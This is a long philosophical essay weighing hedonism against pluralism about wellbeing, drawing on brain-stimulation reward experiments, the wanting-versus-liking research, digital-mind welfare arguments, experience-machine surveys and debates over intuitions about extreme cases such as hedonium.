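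The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect partly by luck. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he recalls implanting a wire in or near a rat's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and putting the rat in an enclosure. Each time it entered a particular corner, he pressed a button that sent a current through the wire for about half a second. The rat wandered off and came back, and after the third pulse it stayed. By rewarding each step in the right direction, Olds could then lead it to any corner an independent observer chose.

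Olds and Milner (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954) called the effect reinforcement, a term for what makes an animal repeat an action. To map it, they let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a large lever in a small box. In one version of the box, rats without current pressed about 25 times in the first hour, by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rats with a rewarding current pressed 200 times or more in the first hour.

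Rats pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation about once every ten seconds where the effect was mild, and more than twice a second where it was strongest. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, describes rats that went on for 24 hours without rest, pressing as often as 5,000 times an hour. Between a quarter and a third of the points that Olds and his colleagues tested produced self-stimulation, while the rats clearly avoided stimulation at only about one in twelve.

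Sceptics suggested that the current merely excited the rats, which then kept bumping into the lever, or that each pulse left something like an itch that the next one relieved. Olds answered them with a maze, which hungry rats ran faster for the current than for food, and without mistakes 24 hours after their last pulse. Rats also tolerated four times as much shock to their feet to reach the lever as hungry rats will tolerate for food. In another experiment, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat in a box that also contained a lever for the current. They almost stopped eating, and would have starved if the experimenters hadn't stepped in.

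Rats will clearly endure a lot to get the current, but this doesn't show how the current feels to them. Olds himself describes Warren Roberts's discovery that, at some points in the brain, an animal that had to stay in the box pressed very rapidly for stimulation, yet fled as soon as it found a way out.

### Patients with electrodes

Doctors have implanted electrodes in patients with severe mental illness, untreatable pain and Parkinson's disease, and these patients can describe what they feel. Olds says their reports were often confused but repeatedly positive. He also says that patients who stimulated themselves were happier and deteriorated less than patients on drugs.

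The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath treated in New Orleans. Heath was trying to cure him of depression and of being gay, and the BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment "shabby and shameful". According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the current gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge told the BBC that it made him very sexually aroused.

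This is some evidence for Smart's contented operator, since the patient apparently reported pleasure. But he was one depressed man with a drug problem, and the description comes from the psychiatrist who was trying to change him. He pressed about once every seven seconds, which could mean that each pulse was delightful or that none satisfied him.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish *wanting* a reward, the pull towards getting it, from *liking* it, the pleasure reaction to having it. The two usually occur together. Scientists can study liking in rats by filming their faces. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes, and rats gape and shake their heads at bitter ones.

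Wanting and pleasure can each occur without the other. Blocking the brain chemical dopamine makes rats less inclined to seek food, but they lick their lips at sugar as much as before, even after experimenters have completely destroyed one of the brain's main dopamine pathways. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* describes rats on amphetamines that pressed a lever frantically for sugar pellets they didn't seem to enjoy any more than usual. A different treatment made rats eat eagerly while their faces suggested that they disliked the food. In two studies, people chose or worked for small doses of addictive drugs although they reported no pleasure from them.

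Lever-pressing is therefore strong evidence of wanting but weak evidence of liking. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that the classic pleasure electrodes "may not generate pleasure after all". If they are right about B-19 and the rats, people in a society of electrode operators might be unable to stop pressing yet not enjoy it much. A hedonist would have no reason to want that society, and an agent that measured pleasure by how often people pressed would be maximizing the wrong thing. Smart stipulated that his operator enjoys himself, so his question about value still stands, but he can't cite the rats to show that such a life is possible.

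Other researchers are more open to the possibility that the stimulation produces pleasure. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, proposes that the brain processes a reward in three parallel channels, which register what and where it is, when it will be available, and how good it is. He thinks the electrical current imitates the signals about timing and goodness but not the one about identity, so the rat learns that the lever brings something valuable without learning what. The goodness signal can steer behaviour without awareness, but if it reaches awareness, a person may feel it as pleasure.

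The signal is also simple on Shizgal's account. For a pulse train of a given length, its strength depends only on the total number of times the stimulated neurons fire, so a hundred neurons firing ten times each have the same effect as twenty firing fifty times each. Someone could imitate such a signal without imitating a meal or a friend, though it would be uncertain whether anyone felt it.

The same uncertainty affects the common claim that stimulating the pleasure centres never becomes boring. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, which argues for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, makes this claim. Shizgal agrees that recent stimulation doesn't weaken the effect as a recent meal weakens the appeal of food. But a rat's continued pressing shows only that it still wants the stimulation, not whether it still enjoys it.

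### Causing liking directly

Researchers can increase liking itself in rats by injecting tiny amounts of a drug into *hedonic hotspots*. These are hard to hit because, according to Berridge and Kringelbach, each is only about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and the one in the nucleus accumbens fills only a tenth of that structure. Injecting the same kind of drug further back in the nucleus accumbens can halve liking reactions. Two of the hotspots also have to work together, because blocking either one stops the other from increasing liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit for liking as small and fragile and the one for wanting as robust, and suggests this may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

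*Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) reports a new hotspot in a part of the brain that receives smell signals. The researchers injected 13 rats with each of three drugs on different days, ran a weak sugar solution into their mouths for a minute and counted their liking reactions frame by frame. The drugs raised the count to 173, 183 and 198 per cent of its level after an inactive injection. In another group of rats, injected closer to the side of the brain, one of the drugs cut the count to 61 per cent.

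None of the drugs produced liking reactions before the sugar arrived; they only amplified the pleasure of tasting it. The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* similarly describes pleasure as a "gloss" that the brain paints onto a sensation. On present evidence, then, a drug can't cause liking without a sensation. This gives pluralists little support, because a few drops of sugar water provided enough sensation.

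The experiment also measured the rats' facial reactions rather than their feelings. Berridge and Kringelbach say that even people can have liking reactions without conscious pleasure, for example to an image shown too briefly for them to notice. Doubling a rat's lip-licking therefore matters to a hedonist only if the rat also feels more pleasure.

Brain damage gives some idea of how much of a mind pleasure needs. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of patients, and as far as anyone could tell, the patients kept most of their pleasures. A person with wider damage, including to areas important for memory and emotion, described "a strong feeling of happiness" when playing games with the researchers. Children born with almost no cortex smile when adults speak to them and giggle when adults play with them.

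These cases suggest that pleasure requires less planning, memory and understanding than philosophers might expect. But the children can't report what they feel, and nobody knows how intense their pleasures are. They also giggled because they were playing with someone, so although their giggles are evidence that pleasure can occur without much cortex, they don't show that it can occur without company.

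### A feeling or an attitude

What an agent would have to build to produce pleasure also depends on what pleasure is. On a felt-quality theory, pleasure is a way an experience feels, so the agent would only have to produce that feeling, even in a mind with no beliefs, no memories and nothing to be glad about.

Even this theory may require slightly more than a bare feeling of pleasure. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends "dimensionalism", the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. Loudness is a dimension of sounds, and nothing can be loud without being a sound. If pleasantness works the same way, even the simplest pleasure must be a pleasant experience of some kind, such as a taste or warmth, but a mind that felt nothing else could still have it.

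On an attitudinal theory such as Feldman's, pleasure is a favourable attitude towards some object or state of affairs. If you are pleased that your sister is coming to dinner, your mind has to represent your sister and the dinner, which a mind that felt only warmth couldn't do. But you would be just as pleased if she had cancelled and you hadn't heard. So the theory requires a mind that can represent things, whether or not they exist. The things can also be trivial, like the endless correct sums in the earlier example, so the mind needs no friends and hardly any knowledge.

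Other philosophers say that a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants to be feeling it. On this view, a compulsive lever-presser isn't necessarily enjoying themselves, because a person can feel driven to get the next pulse without wanting to be in their current state. But Shriver claims that we sometimes feel an intense pleasure without wanting it to continue, which would count against defining pleasure by desire.

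### Pain that doesn't hurt

If pleasantness is something the brain adds to a sensation, unpleasantness may be too, and the evidence for unpleasantness is better because patients can describe it. Shriver distinguishes two pathways in the brain. One registers where a pain is, how intense it is and whether it burns or cuts, and the other makes it unpleasant. People on morphine often say they still feel the pain but it bothers them less. Patients with damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the second pathway, say much the same. In *pain asymbolia*, which can follow damage to the insula, people report pain but show no aversion to whatever is causing it.

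Experiments on rats suggest that aversion can also occur without painful sensation. When researchers used a drug to stimulate the anterior cingulate, rats avoided the place where this had happened, although nothing there had hurt them.

This makes it more plausible that someone could produce pleasantness apart from its usual causes, but it doesn't decide between the theories of pleasure. A felt-quality theorist can say that the patients have lost an unpleasant feeling, and an attitudinal theorist can say that they no longer mind the sensation. Also, what is true of pain may not be true of pleasure. Shriver argues that suffering always involves a desire for it to stop, while pleasure has no fixed connection with desire.

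### Pleasure per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient*, Shulman considers computers that could produce pleasure by running copies of animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals use. He then asks whether a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. According to a reply by Knutsson (2017), Shulman's answer is that it could. Knutsson focuses on this claim about efficiency and doesn't dispute that such technology could create beings with stronger pleasures and pains than ours.

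The worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, but this may not mean that pain is more efficient to produce. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom suggest an evolutionary reason for the difference. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. A designer would have no such reason to keep pleasure weak, and could also remove the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade.

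Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing a *super-beneficiary*. Some of the gains they describe come from digital minds using fewer resources and running faster. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, and each was as happy as the person, the same energy would produce 120 times as much happiness. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the argument does not separate how much each mind benefits from how many minds there are. This distinction matters for deciding what an individual is entitled to, but it does not change the total for a hedonist who adds up pleasure.

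Making minds more energy-efficient doesn't by itself divide hedonists from pluralists, because the ten digital minds might be friends and scientists. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to surpass us in friendship, knowledge and achievement too. Suppose a unit of energy produces 120 units of pleasure in sociable digital minds and 1,200 in minds that feel only bliss. The blissful minds produce ten times as much pleasure, and that ratio would stay the same if computers became a thousand times more energy-efficient and both figures rose a thousandfold.

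The advantage depends on what a designer can leave out. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, although blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. Bostrom's stripped-down minds might also lack memory and language, which friendship and knowledge depend on.

All of this assumes that a computer can feel something. Shulman and Bostrom openly assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They add that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness, but a hedonist can't use those accounts, since an unfelt pleasure has no value. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This principle applies to how we should treat a conscious computer, but it doesn't settle whether a computer with the functions of a brain would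 be conscious.

There is little evidence about whether existing AI systems feel anything, and as of 2026 there is no agreed test. A language model can describe joy, but it learned to do so from people's descriptions, so its words are weak evidence that it feels joy. Developers also train systems with reward signals, but these signals reinforce actions, and the rats and drug users show that reinforcement can occur without pleasure. Specialists in a 2025 survey, told to assume that the first digital mind would exist by 2040, reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Most doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years.

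### Whether the best pleasures need rich minds

A hedonist might accept that simple minds can feel pleasure and still expect the greatest pleasures to need complex minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a larger and "more conscious" mind could contain more pleasure than a smaller one, even if pleasure took up the whole of the smaller mind's attention. If so, a hedonist agent might build minds with memory, imagination and understanding, and its world would look more like the pluralist's.

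The result depends on whether pleasure grows faster or slower than the cost of a mind. Suppose that a mind costing *c* feels *c*ᵃ units of pleasure, and that the agent has 1,000,000 units of resources. The total pleasure is then:

| | 1,000,000 minds costing 1 each | 100 minds costing 10,000 each | One mind costing 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| *a* = 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

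The agent should build the smallest minds that can feel anything if *a* is below 1, and put everything into one enormous mind if *a* is above 1. Minds of about our size would be best only if the relationship changed at about our level, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

The enormous mind might know a great deal but would have nobody to befriend. So even if *a* is above 1, the two theories come closer on knowledge and imagination than on friendship. The hedonist would also need evidence that a larger mind has more pleasure because of what it understands, since the extra capacity could equally hold more of the same bliss.

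An experiment could test this by suppressing one mental capacity at a time, such as memory or the ability to follow what other people are thinking, while stimulating the hotspots as strongly as possible. If the most intense pleasure people could reach fell sharply with each loss, and the drop outweighed the resources saved, the case for rich minds would be much stronger. The patients with brain damage are mild evidence against that case, although they show only what happens to ordinary pleasures, not the greatest possible ones.

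No result of this kind would show that pleasure needs a real friend, since a good enough imitation could please people just as much.

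## What people choose when pleasure and reality separate

Philosophers usually discuss perfect imitations of friendship and achievement through the thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects that you wouldn't.

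Smart's electrode operator enjoys a few simple sensations and knows where they come from. Nozick's machine provides the experience of a whole rich life, so someone who refuses it can't object that its pleasures are crude or monotonous.

### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick gives three reasons for staying out:

1. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.
2. We want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind, but an "indeterminate blob".
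3. The machine confines us to a world that people have made, and many people want to stay open to contact with something deeper.

Nozick then imagines machines that would make up for these losses. A transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you want to be, and a result machine produces in the world any result you would have produced. He thinks we would still want something more, perhaps to live our own lives in contact with reality.

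In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick adds a case that involves no choice about plugging in. Few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the child never discovered. The child becomes an artist, proud of work that friends snicker at, and has a secretly unfaithful spouse and children who only pretend to be loving. Nozick thinks the experience machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses, and that the machine would still be objectionable, but less so, if everyone shared the same illusion.

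### The premise against hedonism

Feldman remarks in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) that different readers find different arguments in Nozick's original four paragraphs. Nozick's explicit premise is that "something matters to us in addition to experience", which he says we learn by imagining the machine and realizing that we would not use it.

That premise is about what people care about, while hedonism is about what is good, so the argument needs another step. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, discusses two candidates from Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten. The first is that whatever matters in itself to the vast majority of reasonable people is good in itself. Buscicchi rejects this because a majority can value something that isn't good. The second, more cautious step is that contact with reality matters to most reasonable people, and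 the best explanation is that such contact really is good for them.

Even the cautious version is only about what benefits a person. It counts against any theory that says only experiences can benefit us, including theories that value experiences other than pleasure. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism is unaffected because it already gives less weight to pleasure in a friend who doesn't exist.

The argument also relies on the testable claims that most people would refuse the machine and that they would do so because they value reality.

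### People who are already plugged in

People may refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they dislike change. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a study in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent swapped, although swapping was free. Psychologists call this irrational preference for things to stay as they are *status quo bias*. Entering the machine means giving up a familiar life for an unfamiliar one, so the bias would favour refusing.

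The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing the choice. His participants read that a stranger had come to their door and told them that, by mistake, they had spent their whole life in an experience machine. They could return to reality, or stay connected and forget the conversation. De Brigard varied the description of reality and gave each version to 24 students. Only three chose to return when reality was a maximum security prison, compared with half when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

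The prison result is weak evidence against pluralism. A prisoner has little freedom or pleasure, so pluralists might also prefer the machine, and Nozick says he isn't comparing the machine with extremely dire alternatives. The Monaco result is more surprising because half the students turned down a life that was both real and attractive. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence such decisions, which would undermine Nozick's explanation of why people refuse.

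Rowland objects that De Brigard has only reversed the bias, because the machine is now the familiar option. Basil Smith points out that people who leave also lose everyone they know. Smith ran a similar test on a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of De Brigard's students in the version closest to Smith's. The preference for staying is therefore not limited to students, but the test doesn't distinguish a dislike of change from attachment to particular people.

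### Boris's choice

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to design a case without these distortions. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven stories each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. But according to Buscicchi, about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. Another tenth added features of their own, such as the machine being frightening.

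In the new story, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live in one or the other for good, and won't remember choosing. The reader has also tried a machine and knows that it works. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring effects on other people, and 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine.

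With so few students, the result is compatible with support for the machine of anywhere from about 44 to 66 per cent in a larger group, so it doesn't show that most people favour it. Weijers concludes only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that experiences are all that matter.

In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 16 points of the 40-point rise in support for the machine to clarifying the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the two lives. He thinks all three changes remove distortions. But choosing for a stranger might also introduce one, because people may care less whether a stranger's achievements are real than whether their own are.

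An earlier version of the Boris story provides a rough test of Nozick's first reason. In that version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine. In the later version, people only felt as if they were making autonomous decisions, and 55 per cent chose it. If really doing things mattered greatly to these students, we would expect a larger drop. But the two groups took part in different years, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

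### Other people and the pill

In 2018 Weijers returned to choices that people make for themselves, and tested how much their relationships matter. He asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a machine that they had already tried and found vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. They would meet no real people in it, only enhanced versions of their favourite ones. He asked what would be best for them, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He gave another 101 adults the same scenario, but added that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own and would have no further contact with them. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

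Much of the reluctance therefore seems to be about losing particular people. Refusing the machine because you would lose your sister isn't obviously a bias. Pluralists count close relationships as good in themselves, so they would expect the machine to become more attractive once those relationships are gone. Hedonists would expect the same because life outside would be lonelier, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

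Hindriks and Douven (2018) varied the method of producing pleasure. Only 29 per cent of their participants would plug into an experience machine, and the share was similar, at 26 per cent, when the alternative was a life of almost entirely unpleasant experiences. But 53 per cent would take a daily pill that made nearly all their experiences pleasant without harming their health.

Yudkowsky's pill replaces the joy of a real discovery. With Hindriks and Douven's pill, a person could still make discoveries and see friends, but would feel better throughout. Buscicchi therefore thinks that this second pill instead tests whether people want their feelings to fit what is happening to them. Someone on it might enjoy a friend's funeral, for example. Wanting feelings to fit events could explain why nearly half refused the pill.

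| Case | What the design removes | Share who preferred reality or refused the pill |
|---|---|---|
| The original machine, tested on students | Nothing | 84% |
| Already in a machine, with wealth in Monaco outside | Attachment to a real life, but it adds attachment to a simulated one | About 50% |
| Boris | Distrust, and attachment to one's own present life | 45% |
| A machine for oneself, already tried | Some distrust and fear of the unknown | 58% |
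| The same machine, with family and friends in their own | Also most of the loss of real relationships | 32% |
| The daily pill | Loss of contact with the real world | 47% |

These figures come from different groups and differently worded questions, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, the original refusals clearly don't isolate how much people value reality. Some aversion also remains, since nearly a third of people would stay outside even after everyone close to them had gone. These people may value reality, or the studies may not have removed every other motive.

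Philosophers don't seem much better at setting such motives aside. Buscicchi describes tests by Guido Löhr in which philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the experience machine, though they were slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had ignored part of the story or added to it.

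### Choosing less happiness in ordinary life

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people about ordinary decisions rather than imaginary machines. One decision was between a job that pays $80,000 and leaves enough time for sleep and a job that pays $140,000 but doesn't. People said which option they would choose and which would make them happier, or give them more of some other kind of wellbeing, such as life satisfaction.

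The answers matched 83 per cent of the time, roughly as both hedonists and pluralists would expect in ordinary life. Some of the mismatches were probably mistakes, but they also followed a pattern. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status all helped to explain people's choices, even after the economists accounted for expected wellbeing.

Purpose and control resemble accomplishment and autonomy, which are on Griffin's list. The happiness of one's family is different, because hedonists can count it too. Social status is a problem for pluralists, because few of them consider it good in itself. If people will give up happiness for status, then the fact that they give up happiness for something doesn't show that the thing is good in itself.

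The same economists later studied a real decision by surveying 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The trade-offs between hospital features implied by the students' rankings differed substantially from those implied by their expected happiness. The trade-offs implied by their expected life satisfaction were closer to those in their rankings.

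These people gave up some happiness for something else, but their lives still contained plenty of both. We can learn little from their choices about how much happiness they would give up if they could have a lifetime of bliss instead.

### Whether choosing something shows that it is good for you

A hedonist can accept all these results. People often choose things that aren't best for themselves, because they feel responsible for others or because they make mistakes. Some participants refused the machine because they had dependents, despite instructions to ignore this. Matthew Silverstein makes the stronger claim that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. Buscicchi thinks this goes too far, given the evidence that wanting and pleasure can separate. Even if pleasure does shape the desire for reality, that desire could still be for something other than pleasure,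 as Crisp said of the love of virtue.

Pluralists can answer with the deceived artist. Parents who wish for a child to have real friends are thinking of the child's good, not of a duty the child should fulfil at the expense of happiness. Nozick thinks we want contact with reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if we didn't want it. This protects him from the charge that he confuses desire with value, but it also limits how much surveys can support his view. A majority choosing the machine wouldn't refute him, and a majority refusing it would support him only if people are good judges of value.

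Weijers avoided part of the problem by asking directly what was best for Boris, but people don't always separate what is good for someone from their own approval of that person. Buscicchi describes a study in which Sven Nyholm asked 182 undergraduates about a doctor called Richard. In one story Richard treats the wounded for the Red Cross, and in the other he carries out executions and experiments in a Nazi death camp. He has the same feelings in both, including satisfaction with his work. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that Richard was happy averaged 4.63 for the first story and 3.54 for the second. These answers fit Smart's claim that calling someone happy partly expresses approval.

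Some pluralists have replaced the choice with a comparison. Eden Lin imagines two lives that feel exactly the same throughout, one real and one in a machine, and asks whether they are equally good. Neither life is more familiar or more pleasant, so status quo bias is less likely to affect the answer. Buscicchi objects that this makes the real life a "freebie", because anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters will prefer the real life, which is just as pleasant. The comparison might show that reality has some value, but like Ross's two worlds, it doesn't show how much pleasure that value could outweigh.

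### Worlds made for other people

An agent that filled the world with pleasure would be choosing for billions of others, and probably creating new minds as well. The experiments barely test this, because the researchers usually told people to ignore everyone else. A person who would happily enter a machine might be horrified to see someone else put in one. None of the surveys covered a case like that of Carlsmith's Phoebe, who was plugged in after refusing.

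A new mind that began in bliss would also have no sister to leave behind and no familiar routine to prefer, so two of the main reasons for refusing the machine wouldn't apply to it. People might therefore be more willing to create such minds than to become like them. Or they might be less willing, because nobody would gain from the change as Boris might.

The researchers offered people a much happier life, but didn't raise the offer step by step to find the point at which each person would accept. The results therefore can't show how people would weigh friendship against ten or a thousand times as much pleasure, an exchange that a powerful agent might make possible.

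Even if an agent let everybody choose, most people could end up in machines that a majority had at first refused. In Weijers's 2018 survey, a majority refused the machine while their families and friends were still in the world, but a majority accepted it once those people had gone. If people acted on those answers, the first to enter would give their friends a reason to follow.

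## Whether extreme cases show which theory is true

Nozick's experience machine is one of many imaginary cases that philosophers use against hedonism. I. J. Good thought that pleasure produced by electrodes in the brain was enough to show that the theory is absurd. Hedonists often reply that our reactions to such strange cases are poor evidence, and some explain these reactions without assuming that pluralism is true. But their explanations may also undermine the intuitions that hedonists rely on.

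### Why ordinary cases can't decide

Suppose a woman gives up her weekend to help an old friend move house. Hedonists and pluralists will both approve, so this case and others like it give us no reason to prefer either theory. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits both theories equally well. To choose between the theories by their verdicts, we need a case where people have only the pleasure or only the friend.

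Pluralists, more than hedonists, need a case in which the two theories disagree. If the theories agreed about every case, hedonists could still say that theirs was simpler, because it explains every verdict with one final good.

Pleasure can be separated from other goods in ordinary life, without any new technology. A man might enjoy his marriage for forty years and never learn that his wife is unfaithful. He would have the pleasure of a faithful marriage without a faithful wife. Hedonium removes many more goods at once and adds an enormous amount of pleasure. Only the removal of the other goods helps us choose between the theories. The amount of pleasure matters when we ask how much those goods are worth.

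### The GDP analogy

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that one such case is enough to reject a theory, even if the case never happens. Suppose someone believes that gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, is what fundamentally matters. A critic describes a society where higher GDP doesn't make people better off. The believer might reply that it would make them better off, even in that society. But if the believer admits that they would stop maximizing GDP if it didn't, then GDP was never what fundamentally mattered to them, whether or not their reply is correct.

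Hedonists similarly reply that pleasure may need something like a human life. In the post's example, pleasure and human lives also go together, because God promises extra resources to anyone who uses them to create happy human beings. A hedonist would then fill the universe with people, but only because of the promise. Someone who would choose the people without the promise, even if that meant less total pleasure, is not a hedonist.

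The same test applies to other theories. According to the post, it would probably trouble people who think that only satisfied preferences matter, because someone could create simple minds with easily satisfied preferences and no preference about continuing to exist.

The argument shows what a person cares about, which may differ from what is good. Most people accept that welfare matters more than GDP, so they can use welfare to judge cases where the two diverge. Hedonists and pluralists have no such shared standard. A hedonist could say, "I would stop maximizing pleasure, but I would be wrong to." The post calls the hedonist's acceptance of hedonium "conceivable" but "pretty absurd", an objection that is only as strong as the intuition behind it.

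People may also be reacting to the action in an extreme case rather than to its consequences. Smart points out that a utilitarian evaluates the consequences first and then the action. Someone like Ross might agree that an action has the best consequences and still call it wrong because it breaks a promise. If an agent destroys a city to make hedonium, we may be horrified by the killing rather than by the world that results. A better test compares two worlds created without harming anyone, one full of hedonium and the other with less pleasure but with friends and scientists.

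### The deluded sadist

Smart suggests that people mistake things that regularly have bad effects for things that are bad in themselves. He imagines a universe with only one sentient being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in torment, and who delights in it. He asks whether that universe is better or worse than an empty one, and whether it is worse than a universe whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but is saddened by it. Moore thought that such pleasures could be bad in themselves. Smart prefers the universe with the deluded sadist, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

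Smart admits that it is hard not to feel repugnance at the sadist, and explains the feeling as a learned association. If we had received an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would now find the taste immediately unpleasant. In the same way, he argues, we learn to dislike sadism because sadists in our world invariably do harm. If some odd law of psychology made sadists' schemes always backfire and do good, we would feel better disposed towards them.

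A hedonist can also explain revulsion at hedonium. People who spend their days high on drugs often neglect their children and their health, so we may have learned to dislike passive bliss even when it does no harm.

But Smart also says that we easily confuse the two kinds of badness when a state of mind almost always has bad effects, and easily tell them apart when its effects are mixed. Knowledge and friendship have mixed effects, since a diagnosis can ruin someone's last good year and friends can bring grief. By Smart's standard, we should be fairly good at separating the value of knowledge and friendship from the value of their effects. His explanation therefore works better for our dislike of sadism than for our attachment to truth.

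### Hare on unusual cases

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, gives a more general reason to distrust intuitions about strange cases. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as not lying, and feel guilty when they break them. They need such principles because they often have no time to work out an action's consequences and easily deceive themselves in their own favour. At the *critical* level, they set their moral intuitions aside and look for a judgement they could accept no matter whose position they were in. They also use critical thinking to choose the principles they follow at the intuitive level.

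Strong feelings can persist even when someone knows they are misplaced. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. A guard asks what is in it, and Hare lies. He is quite sure he ought to lie, yet he feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

Hare says the same about two cases that critics use against utilitarianism. In one, a sheriff hangs an innocent man for the general good, knowing that nobody will find out. In the other, from Williams, someone can save nineteen innocent men by shooting a twentieth. Well brought up people recoil from both actions. Hare thinks a utilitarian should expect this, because a good upbringing prepares people for common cases and these are bizarre. A hedonist can add that anyone who would give up all friendship for pleasure is dangerous in ordinary life, so a good upbringing will also make us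 recoil from hedonium.

Hare uses seat belts to show why unusual cases shouldn't lead us to reject a principle. Suppose wearing a seat belt reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in the other 5 per cent. For instance, a belt might keep an unconscious driver in a burning car when he would otherwise have been thrown clear. It is still rational to wear one.

This is good advice about which rules to follow, but a case too rare to change the rule we should teach can still show what the rule is for. The burning car shows that a seat belt is only a means to safety, because nobody thinks the belt is worth having once it makes the driver less safe. The Forum post uses the separation of GDP from welfare in the same way.

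We can judge the burning car by the driver's injuries, but it is harder to find a standard for judging hedonium. Hare hopes that critical thinking can provide one without appealing to moral intuitions. His method requires us to do "the best, all in all, for all the parties", which leaves open whether pleasure alone is best for them.

Hare's advice also depends on which cases we are likely to meet. He tells us to weigh a principle's good or bad effects in a case against the probability of that case. If someone learned to produce pleasure directly on a large scale, cases that separate pleasure from friendship might become common. Hedonists could still say that our old intuitions about these cases were unreliable, but they could no longer dismiss the cases as fantastic.

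### Imagining the utility monster

Nozick's *utility monster* gains so much more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta 2021) quotes Derek Parfit's reply that the monster's quality of life would have to be millions of times as high as that of anyone we know. Parfit compares this to the gap between our lives at their best and those of barely conscious creatures. He concludes that we can't imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way", and that this casts doubt on the force of the example.

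Hedonium raises a similar difficulty. If it is one enormous mind, its pleasure may be as hard for us to imagine as the monster's. If it is a vast number of small minds, we may be able to imagine one of them, but not how many there are. In either case, people who recoil from hedonium haven't fully imagined what is supposed to make it good, and neither have hedonists who approve of it.

Barta replies to Parfit that a theory should cover possible utility monsters as well as actual ones, and that people may one day create one. This answers the objection that utility monsters don't exist, but it doesn't make such a monster's life easier to imagine.

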